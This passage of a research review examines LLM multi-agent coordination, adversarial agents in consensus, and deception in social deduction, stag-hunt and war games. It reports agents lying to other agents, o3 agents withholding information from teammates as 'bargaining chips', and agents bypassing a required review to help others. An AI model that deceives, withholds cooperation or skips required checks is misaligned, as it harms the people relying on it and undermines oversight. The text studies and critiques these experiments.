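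The adversaries were also easy to stop. Anand and Pappas told some to push the numbers up and others to push them down, but did not tell them about the filter, which is designed to remove extreme values. The filter worked even with more adversaries than the classical condition allows, probably because their behavior was so predictable. An adversary that proposed numbers within the range of the honest agents' values could get past it.

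Most decisions involve words rather than numbers, and written answers have no highest or lowest value. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore had each agent score its neighbours' answers, discard up to a fixed number of those it rated below its own, and revise its answer using the rest. They compared this method with an existing one that relies on each sender's stated confidence. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence.

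The difference was large on 30 common-sense questions, for which the strong agents ran on GPT-5. When all seven agents could talk to each other, the existing method reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 85% to 17%. With the filter, their accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. On 100 mathematics problems, with older models, the filter protected the agents from bad advice but raised the group's average accuracy only from 53.7% to 54.1%. The filter also requires agents that can recognise a wrong answer, whereas filtering numbers only requires sorting them.

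### The size and shape of the network

The agents in these consensus games could mostly hear from everyone. In AgentsNet, each agent can write only to its neighbours, so information from more distant agents has to pass through others. Some networks have a few agents with many links, some have close-knit clusters with shortcuts between them, and some link agents that are near each other on a map. A network succeeds only if all its agents' final answers are consistent with one another.

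| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on 0 or 1 | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Choose exactly one leader | 96% | 89% | 92% |
| Form pairs until no two free neighbours remain | 55% | 75% | 33% |
| Join a group that no neighbour is in | 58% | 62% | 22% |
| Choose coordinators so that every link has one, with none to spare | 40% | 73% | 27% |

Agreeing on a value was the easiest task for all three models. The last three tasks are harder because the right choice for one agent depends on what its neighbours choose at the same time. If two neighbours in the red group both switch to blue, they still clash.

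Grötschla and colleagues also tested networks of 20 to 100 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model. Its scores fell steadily as the networks grew and were near zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. Strict scoring explains part of this drop, much as the need for every private fact did in the larger HiddenBench groups. If each agent independently made a fitting choice 97% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and one of 100 only 5% of the time. Strict scoring is still appropriate for jobs in which one clash ruins the result.

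The shape of the network determines how long the agents need. Let *D* be the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart. It is 2 in a star, where every other agent is linked to a central one, and 99 in a chain of 100. Grötschla and colleagues allowed 2*D* + 1 rounds for agreeing on a value and choosing a leader, enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. But the agents also had to settle on a method in that time. In some transcripts they agreed on one too late to carry it out. In others, an agent assumed a strategy and followed it without telling its neighbours.

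Shape also limits how many adversaries a network can tolerate. Let κ be the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. As Anand and Pappas explain, guaranteed agreement then requires not only *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1 but also

*B* < κ/2.

Removing two agents from a ring can separate the rest, so κ is 2 and the network cannot tolerate even one adversary, however many honest agents it has. Anand and Pappas also tested a densely linked network where the conditions for their filter hold with up to four adversaries. The agents there usually agreed without the filter, so it added little.

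Sparse networks of LLM agents may be especially vulnerable to deception, because agents tend to believe their neighbours, and an agent whose only link to the rest of the network runs through a liar has no second report to check. In AgentsNet, Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what they heard, including wrong claims about the network and poor strategies. This trust usually helped, since an agent that noticed a clash between two others could tell them how to fix it, but none of the agents was trying to deceive the others.

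## Helping and coordinating when interests are aligned

A group of agents can fail even when none of them lies, because they may be unwilling to help each other, unable to do their own part, or unsure what the others will do.

### When helping is free

Yadav and colleagues made helping as easy as they could in their experiment. Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. There were 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and a public list showed who held each one. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. Agents could send any number of messages, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent.

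A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it and nothing for the agents that had supplied the information. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to help or to refuse, while an agent that followed its instructions to maximise the group's revenue would always help. Cooperation is harder in social dilemmas, because helping leaves the helper worse off.

A task takes two rounds. In one, an agent asks for what it lacks and its colleagues send it, and in the next the agent submits the task. The group should therefore finish about

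10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 rounds / 2) = 200 tasks.

A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted finished 204. It beat the estimate slightly because copies of the pieces spread, so agents sometimes already had what they needed.

The table shows finished tasks as a percentage of 204, with and without software taking over one side of the exchange. A low score when software asks should mean the agents don't help. A low score when software answers should mean they don't ask for what they need or don't submit finished work.

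| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents finished 34 tasks without software's help, 31 when software made the requests and 194 when software answered them, so their problem was helping each other. In the same three conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents finished 161, 202 and 182. They answered requests almost perfectly, but finished slightly fewer tasks than they could have because they asked for too little or too late. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents did poorly because they were bad at making requests, though they answered them well.

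Each task needs four pieces, so small lapses add up, as they do with the private facts in a hidden profile. The o3 agents truthfully answered about 62% of the automated requests, which would make the chance of getting four truthful answers only about 15% (0.62⁴). This matches o3's score partly by luck, since the software repeated its requests every round, but it illustrates how a group can get very little done even when its agents usually help.

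### Unwilling or overloaded?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the o3 agents withheld information deliberately. Each agent wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required bargaining. The content of each piece was a number labelled "value", which may have made the pieces look like goods with a price.

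The explanation doesn't fit o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, even though its agents had answered 95% of requests before and almost never wrote about withholding. The software requested every missing piece in every round, and the number of messages may have distracted the agents. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95%, a failure unrelated to refusing to help. GPT-5-mini's score fell too, so the "software asks" column probably exaggerates how unwilling some models were. The evidence that o3 was unwilling to help is stronger, because both its notes and the requests it left unanswered support that conclusion.

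### Three cheap remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three small changes. The first explicitly told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as possible. The second paid agents a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information they shared. The third hid everyone's earnings, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The percentages are again shares of 204 tasks.

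| Model | No change | Procedure | Bonus | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which supports the view that its agents could help but lacked an incentive to. Even with the bonus, they reached only half of the ideal score.

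Yadav and colleagues interpret the gains from the procedure as evidence that it fixes incompetence. But the procedure also tells agents to answer requests, and it helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did, even though that model scored 95% when it only had to ask and submit. Knowing which remedy works best therefore doesn't reliably show why the agents did poorly. This hardly matters to someone who wants a working team, since the procedure is three sentences long and no model did worse with it.

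Hiding the earnings may have made some agents less competitive, but the change also removed other information, so it is hard to say what helped. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, though its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

### Does capability predict cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues report that more capable models do not cooperate more. They measured capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The correlation between this rating and the number of finished tasks was 0.16 (*p* = 0.71).

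That is weak evidence of no relationship. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a strong positive or negative relationship. People's votes on chatbot answers are also an imperfect measure of how well a model works as an agent, and the number of finished tasks depends on both willingness and competence. Still, o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, which shows that a capable model can cooperate badly.

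When software made the requests, all four OpenAI models scored 30% or less and the four from other companies scored 70% or more. This suggests that how a developer trains a model affects its willingness to help more than the model's general ability does, though such a pattern is easy to find after the fact among only eight models.

The models ranked similarly in games of 10 and 30 rounds, although o3 rose from 15% of the ideal in the shorter games to 25% in the longer ones. Doubling the number of agents to 20 lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the ideal from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%.

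These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may have the opposite fault. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that four models often did favours for other agents with no shared reward, even when this bypassed a required review.

### Predicting a copy of oneself

Agents that are willing and able to help may still have to act before they can talk, for example when two robots lose their radio link. What they should do depends on whether they need to make the same choice or different ones.

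Suppose two copies of a model see the same *K* options and choose independently, picking option *k* with probability *pₖ*. The probability that they choose the same option is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_K².

Two copies that have nothing to tell them apart can match perfectly if both always pick the same option. With *K* options, the probability that they match is always at least 1/*K*, so the probability that they choose differently is at most 1 − 1/*K*. With two options, they can split up at most half the time, however well they reason.

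An agent that knows its partner is a copy can reason that whatever it decides, the partner will decide too. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this into a formal condition. If *u*(*s*, *s*) is what each player gets when both follow strategy *s*, exact copies should settle on a strategy for which

*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *s′*)

for every alternative *s′*. This reasoning favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, and six of the nine models they tested always cooperated there when told that the other player was 100% similar. GPT-5.4 mini never did. But when two copies must choose different options, the best strategy they can share is to toss a coin.

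In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on both kinds of game. Each model played one round against a copy of itself, without exchanging messages, and was told that the other player was the same model. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by deviating alone. A pair scored 0 if it did as well as the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, 1 if it reached the best joint result and −1 if it reached the worst.

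Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. The small open models often did well when the players had to match. But when the players had to choose differently, several of these models scored below −0.5, worse than random choice, because both copies kept making the same choice.

However, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required its two copies to make different choices, which copies with identical information could not do. The copies must have used some difference between them, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. The paper's explanation, that the copies had no player number to break the tie, therefore seems wrong for the stronger models.

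Success with one partner did not carry over to larger groups. In games with four to six agents and three possible actions, nearly every score was below the equilibrium. Only the open models played these games, because running the two stronger ones would have cost too much.

### Obvious choices

Even when copies of a language model only have to match each other's choices, they need a reason to pick one option over another. People often use focal points, which are options that stand out. For example, when people have to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a partner, many choose 1, 50 or 100.

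Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions of this kind that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. The main comparison used open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120B. When asked to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose central options while people also relied on cultural associations. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or exceeded the human level.

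More reasoning didn't help agents coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. Models from the same family made matching choices more often than models in mixed groups, so a test on copies can overstate how well agents from different developers would coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that frontier agents fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple settings.

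### Splitting up and meeting

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same agents can choose different targets when they need to split up and the same target when they need to work together. In their benchmark, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. They choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Some targets must be split, so an agent gets one only if its partner chooses another. Others are shared, and both agents must choose the same one at once. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, with identical prompts except that one was the "Leader" and the other the "Follower". The table shows how often they collected all eight targets.

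| How the agents reason | Split targets | Shared targets | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most useful target | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Divide the work by role | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Predicting the partner's choice helps with split targets but is unreliable. If both agents want the red ball, for example, each may predict that the other will take it and choose blue instead, so they collide again. With split targets, the agents' predictions were right only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier moves did not improve them. With shared targets, the predictions were right about 90% of the time, but agents that just picked the most useful target already succeeded. Prediction made results slightly worse there, because when several targets looked equally good, each agent had to guess which one the other would favour.

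*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar trap in groups of ten agents that had to guess numbers without seeing each other's guesses. Agents running on Qwen3 often recognised that the group was swinging back and forth but couldn't work out how to stop it.

Yuan and colleagues have each agent first work out whether a target needs one agent or both, then divide the targets by role. The Leader might start at the top of the list and the Follower halfway down, while both go to the first shared target. Agents need both a role and a rule for using it. With all randomness switched off, agents that picked the most useful target never collected all the split targets, even when they had role names. Agents given the new instructions but no roles succeeded 0.7% of the time. When they were also named "A0" and "A1", they succeeded 93% of the time, and with the names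 "Leader" and "Follower", they succeeded every time.

Much of the agents' success at meeting had depended on seeing the targets in the same order. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one agent, pairs that picked the most useful target succeeded 95% of the time with split targets but never with shared ones. Agents that divided the work by role still succeeded 93% of the time with shared targets, mostly by sorting the names themselves.

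The result held for three other open models, but Yuan and colleagues tested none of the strongest ones. The instructions they gave the agents also described the kinds of target in the benchmark, so the agents had less to work out than they would in an unfamiliar job.

### Rolling dice

When nobody has assigned roles, copies of an agent can still take different ones by choosing at random. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that identical agents with identical observations cannot reach the best result in a splitting game without randomness. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that the agents will still act alike if they all see the same random number, so each needs its own.

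Yuan and colleagues play down this option. They calculate that two copies without roles can collect the eight split targets in the minimum of four steps with a probability of at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

But the agents had ten steps, enough to finish even after six collisions. Two agents that chose evenly at random among the remaining targets would finish within the limit about 98% of the time, nearly as often as agents with roles. The models did much worse, so they failed because they randomised poorly, not because of a mathematical limit.

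Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested whether newer models use randomness if they have a tool for it. Each of 81 agents on a grid had to choose one of three roles that none of its six neighbours had. This is much like the AgentsNet task of joining a group that no neighbour is in. The agents had no memory and could not send messages, but they could roll a die whose odds they set.

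Such a group can get stuck when an agent clashes with one neighbour in its current role but would clash with two in another role and three in the remaining one. In 96 trials of this situation, Claude Opus 5.5 rolled the die and changed role 21 times. On average, it gave a 74% probability to staying, 26% to the role with two clashes and almost nothing to the role with three. GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never changed role. The Claude agents removed every clash from the grid after 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and 34 from another, while the other three groups still had between 17 and 22 clashes after 40 rounds.

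Neighbours on the grid never moved at the same time, so the die only had to get agents out of dead ends. Agents did collide in Wang's second test, where 12 of them travelled in opposite directions along three lanes. Without a die, an average of about three of the 12 GPT-6.2 Astra agents were stuck in each round, because a blocked agent repeated its answer about 19 times in 20. With a die, the average was below 1.5. Blocked Claude Opus 5.5 agents changed their answers about half the time even without a die, and they sorted themselves into one-way lanes sooner without it.

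## Games in which some players lie

In a social deduction game, a few players know who is on which side and have a reason to lie. They hide among a majority who don't know and must decide whom to believe.

### One round of Werewolf

In a common version of Werewolf, also called Mafia, two of the eight players are werewolves and know each other. The others are four villagers, a doctor and a seer, and each knows only their own role. Every night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, the doctor chooses someone to protect, and the seer learns one player's role. Every day, the survivors talk and then vote to expel someone. The villagers' side wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

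Suppose the werewolves kill Ann on the first night and the seer learns that Ben is a werewolf. In the morning she can accuse him, but she cannot prove it, and Ben can answer that he is the real seer and she is the werewolf. The other four loyal players cannot check either claim. If they believe Ben and expel the seer, one more wrong vote will usually lose them the game. If the seer says nothing, she may live longer, but nobody benefits from what she knows.

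### Why a win rate is hard to interpret

Playing well takes two skills, deceiving and detecting deception. Let *w*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the werewolves win when model *a* plays them and model *b* plays everyone else. Comparing how well models deceive requires varying *a* with *b* fixed, and comparing how well they detect deception requires varying *b* with *a* fixed. Many studies have one model play every part, so they measure only *w*(*a*, *a*), which rises if the model gets better at lying or worse at noticing lies.

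The rules also favour the werewolves. Suppose every vote expels a random survivor and the doctor never saves anyone. The first vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/7, which leaves the villagers' side with a 7/15 chance of winning. Otherwise its chance is 2/15. Its overall chance is

2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 ≈ 0.23,

so werewolves who never said a word would win 77% of the time. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), which used these roles for 100 games between LLM agents, the werewolves won 70, the villagers' side won 10, and 20 had no winner. That result says little about how well the werewolves lied.

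In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) had ten agents, three of them traitors, play a similar game ten times per model. GPT-4o's traitors survived 93% of the time, compared with 33% for both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Curvo suggests that models may be getting better at deceiving faster than at detecting deception. But the same model played both sides in every game, and GPT-4o's loyal agents voted for a traitor only 10% of the time, compared with about 55% for the other two models. A loyal agent voting at random on the first day would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time. GPT-4o's traitors may have survived because they lied well or because its loyal agents were unusually gullible, and only games between different models could separate these explanations.

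Curvo also wanted to see how trust develops over several rounds, so each agent kept a written memory of its suspicions and alliances. The agents changed their vote from one day to the next 84% to 97% of the time. Much of this switching probably doesn't reflect unstable trust, because an agent whose suspect has just left the game has to choose another. And if the loyal players never catch a traitor, the game is over after two days, too soon to learn much about lasting trust.

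Public tournaments come closer to separating the two skills. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 31,500 games of Werewolf between leading models of February 2026, hosted by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It rates each model separately in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall ratings and helped their side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their side when playing the seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. By 2 April, GPT-5.4 ranked first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A smaller tournament, Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, also rates seven models separately as werewolf and as villager, though each pair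 of models played only ten matches.

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that the models can notice when a player's votes and public claims don't match. No people took part in the tournament, so the ratings can't show whether the models play better or worse than people. Skill at Werewolf also doesn't imply skill at other games with hidden information. Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the most.

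### Judging single statements

Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure lying and detection directly. After each statement in their games, the speaker privately recorded whether it had been deceptive, for example by leaving something out or making something up. The other players recorded whether they thought it was deceptive. This gives two measures:

precision = deceptive statements flagged / all statements flagged,

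recall = deceptive statements flagged / all deceptive statements.

The paper reports a precision of 72% and a recall of 48%. A precision of 72% sounds good, but the speakers had marked about 70% of all statements as deceptive, so an agent that flagged everything would have done about as well. It is more useful to compare how often agents flagged each kind of statement. By the paper's own counts, they flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. (These counts don't match the reported recall.)

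The labels are doubtful because villagers, who have no secret allegiance to hide, marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly as many as the werewolves' 76%. They were probably counting caution and hedging as deception. The paper's summary also gives very different totals from its results section (7,320 statements rather than 324), and the paper doesn't name the model that played. The design is better than just measuring a win rate, but the numbers aren't very reliable. Still, agents seem to learn something as a game goes on, since average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%.

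A later benchmark, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), measures an observer's beliefs about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. This avoids having to ask the speaker whether it lied.

### A comparison with people

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o agents with 28 played online by people. In both sets, two culprits hid among about ten players. A detector, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript with the roles removed and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one suspect was a culprit.

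| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |

With ten players, a random pair of names would include at least one of the two culprits about 38% of the time (1 − 8/10 × 7/9). The detector named both culprits in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones.

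Kao and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that LLMs deceive better than people do. The overall difference is smaller than its standard error even if one treats all 198 transcripts as independent, which they are not, because they come from 63 games cut off at different days. On day 4, people deceived better than LLMs, though only 17 games lasted that long.

The transcripts also differ in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six, so a GPT-4o game ran to about 30,000 words and a human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not overwhelm the detector, because it did better when it saw more days. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, which are useful clues however long the transcript is. GPT-4o also wrote every player's messages in its games. If all ten players sound alike, the culprits are hard to identify even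 if they lie badly.

### Vague answers

In the computer game *Among Us*, crewmates do small jobs while impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version, each with four to eight agents. All the agents used Llama 3.2, a family of open models from 2024. Another model, Gemini, then sorted the agents' statements by type of deception.

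It classed 91.2% of them as equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, but no form of deception predicted who won. The number of impostors mattered most. Crews won more often when they ejected more players, but not when they talked more.

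Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague. That is plausible, but the figures may overstate how much the agents deceived, because the published categories include none for honest statements and the analysis also covers crewmates, who had no killings to hide. Some of the equivocation is probably the ordinary vagueness of a small model with little to report. Games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. The finding that deception rarely helped comes from one old model family, whereas the ratings in *Game Arena* suggest that some newer models benefit from playing the deceptive role well.

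### Training a model to spot liars

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the detection of deception using a simplified form of Avalon, a game about secret sabotage. Three of the five players are good and two are evil. In each round, a small team goes on a mission, and any evil member can secretly make it fail. An "investigator", who is always good, must work out which two of the other four players are evil. A random guess is right one time in six. Mission results sometimes prove that a player is evil, for example when the investigator goes on a failed mission with just one other player. But they were enough to identify both evil players in only 12 of the 250 games in the collection, so the investigator usually has to judge what the players say.

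Language models wrote all the dialogue, following one of 37 assigned tactics, such as sharing evidence, telling half-truths or accusing their accuser. Saad and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-8B on examples of an investigator's reasoning and tested it on 25 new games.

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two culprits |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 of 25 |
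| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 of 25 |

The gaps between the top models could easily be luck, since there were only 25 games. But current models clearly do much better than chance, and a small model can learn to match them on this kind of text.

It is less clear whether the skill transfers to human liars. In 20 games of full Avalon between people, the best of the trained versions named exactly the right pair in seven. The untrained model did so in four games with the same prompt, but in eight with a different one. Training did help the model judge individual rounds, mostly because it missed fewer culprits. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the invented dialogue probably lacks many of the hesitations and changes of subject of real arguments. They have not yet tested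 the detector outside the game.

Another approach is to detect deception from a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes work from 2025 by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who did this in *Among Us*. The method requires access to the model, which an agent dealing with another company's agent would not normally have.

### Broken promises

In social deduction games, agents lie about who they are. They can also lie about what they will do. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, four agents played five rounds of a stag hunt. Hunting hare always earned an agent 3 points, while hunting stag earned 10 if all four did so and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each agent sent the others one word. In some games the researchers replaced one agent with a program that always said "stag" and then hunted hare.

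Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other three will all do so is above 3/10. The group couldn't exclude the liar, so once its habit was clear, the best response was to hunt hare for the rest of the game. The other agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the last. In games without a liar, the rate fell only from 98% to 85%. Most agents therefore quickly stopped trusting the liar, but many kept trying to cooperate when doing so could only lose them points.

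The average combines models that behaved very differently. In the main test, Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 always switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B usually went back to stag at some point. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points a round, and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model tested, switched to hare for good in all 17 of its four-player games but in only 8 of its 14 six-player games. GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round, before any betrayal, in 12 of 27 games. In one of those games, it did so because it interpreted differences in how the others had capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty.

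Whether agents over-correct is easier to see with a less consistent liar. In a second test, the program always promised to hunt stag but did so only half the time. If the three other agents had kept hunting stag, they would have averaged 5 points a round, more than the safe 3. Instead, their rate of choosing stag fell from 97% to 48%, and they averaged 2.37, less than if they had never trusted anybody. They over-corrected as a group, though each had some reason to. If the other two honest agents each hunt stag with probability *q*, then stag is the better choice only if

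½ × *q*² > 3/10,

which means that *q* must be at least about 0.77. Once one or two agents waver, the rest do better by giving up too.

### Who can hear whom

The same study also changed the communication network, at first without a liar. In a ring, each agent received messages only from its two neighbours. In a star, the central agent received messages from all the others, who received messages only from it. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

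| | Everyone hears everyone | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes who can hear whom | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompt doesn't mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that missing messages do little harm by themselves, and that cooperation collapses because agents start to worry about what they can't see. But the wording of the prompts could explain much of the difference. The prompt that described the network also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players and the past moves of players whose messages an agent couldn't see. Even when agents could see every message, they cooperated fully in 77% of rounds with the ordinary prompt and in 100% when that prompt left out the number of players.

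In the star network, honest agents hunted stag 24% of the time with no liar, 28% with a liar at the edge and 13% with a liar in the centre. When the liar was in the centre, the other agents had no second message to check against its promise.

### A record of past honesty

People often deal with liars by remembering who has lied before. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, gave agents a record of who had lied in a war game studied at a five-day workshop. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents, each linked to about five others, built up industry and armies, which used up a shared natural resource. If it ran out, everyone lost. Agents could also attack their neighbours, and each turn they announced whether they would attack next, and whom.

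Without permission to lie, agents failed to do what they had announced 44% of the time. When the prompt said they could lie, the rate rose to 65%. In most of these cases, an agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. No more than about 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

These are not all necessarily lies. The researchers compared each announcement with the agent's action one turn later, when armies had changed and the named target might have become stronger, so an agent that honestly changed its mind would count as a liar. The increase of 21 percentage points after agents received permission is better evidence of deliberate deception than the 44% is.

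In some runs, each agent also saw how truthful its neighbours had been so far. The overall rate of false announcements stayed about the same, but broken promises of peace, already rare, became rarer. The share of runs in which the resource ran out fell from 13% to zero, and more of the resource was left at the end. But 13% was probably only about four runs in 30, so chance could explain the drop to zero. The study also didn't measure whether agents paid less attention to neighbours with a bad record, so we don't know whether the record worked by making agents more careful about whom they believed.

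### Lying under instructions

The prompts in *The Traitors* told the traitors to deceive, and those in *WOLF* told the werewolves to mislead the others, although some of these papers describe deception as emerging naturally from the players' incentives. An agent that lies in such a game is following instructions, so its lies are weak evidence of whether it would lie unasked. A poor score at deception is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to lie well or may be reluctant to. The measures are unsettled too. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, acknowledges that earlier research on deception inspired its measures but doesn't validate them for LLMs.

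The results on detecting lies also transfer poorly to ordinary work, because players in these games know that somebody is lying, while an agent at work usually has no such warning. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents in networks who weren't warned tended to believe whatever their neighbours told them. But a warning can also do harm. Berdoz and colleagues found that agents agreed less often after hearing about adversaries who didn't exist.

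Lies are also much rarer outside these games, and that changes what an accusation is worth. Suppose an agent flags 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones, as the players in *WOLF* did. When about 72% of statements are deceptive, as in the counts behind those rates, 77% of its accusations are right. If only 1% of statements were deceptive, Bayes' rule gives

(0.57 × 0.01) / (0.57 × 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.99) ≈ 0.013,

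so about 99% of its accusations would be false. An agent this suspicious would be useless as a colleague, even though its precision in the game looked respectable.

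## Trust games and markets with better-informed sellers

Werewolf players lie because the rules require it. Economists have long studied a more ordinary situation, in which nobody has to cheat but a player can earn more by cheating. People have played such games for real money for decades.

### The trust game

In the trust game, a sender has $10 and gives any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the gift, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A gift of $5 becomes $15. If the receiver returns $6, the sender finishes with $11, and if the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with $5. In general, a sender who gives *x* to a receiver who returns a share *r* of the tripled amount finishes with

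10 − *x* + 3*rx*

dollars, so trust pays only if *r* is more than one third.

A receiver who cares only about money would return nothing in a single game, and a sender who expects this would give nothing. Human senders usually give about half their money. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, cite a meta-analysis in which receivers returned 37% on average. At that rate, a sender who gives all $10, which the game triples, gets back just over $11 and gains little more than $1.

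The best-known trust-game test of LLM agents is *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4, playing 53 invented characters, gave $6.90 on average, compared with $6.00 for people in an earlier experiment. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust closely resembled people's, and that smaller models were a weaker match.

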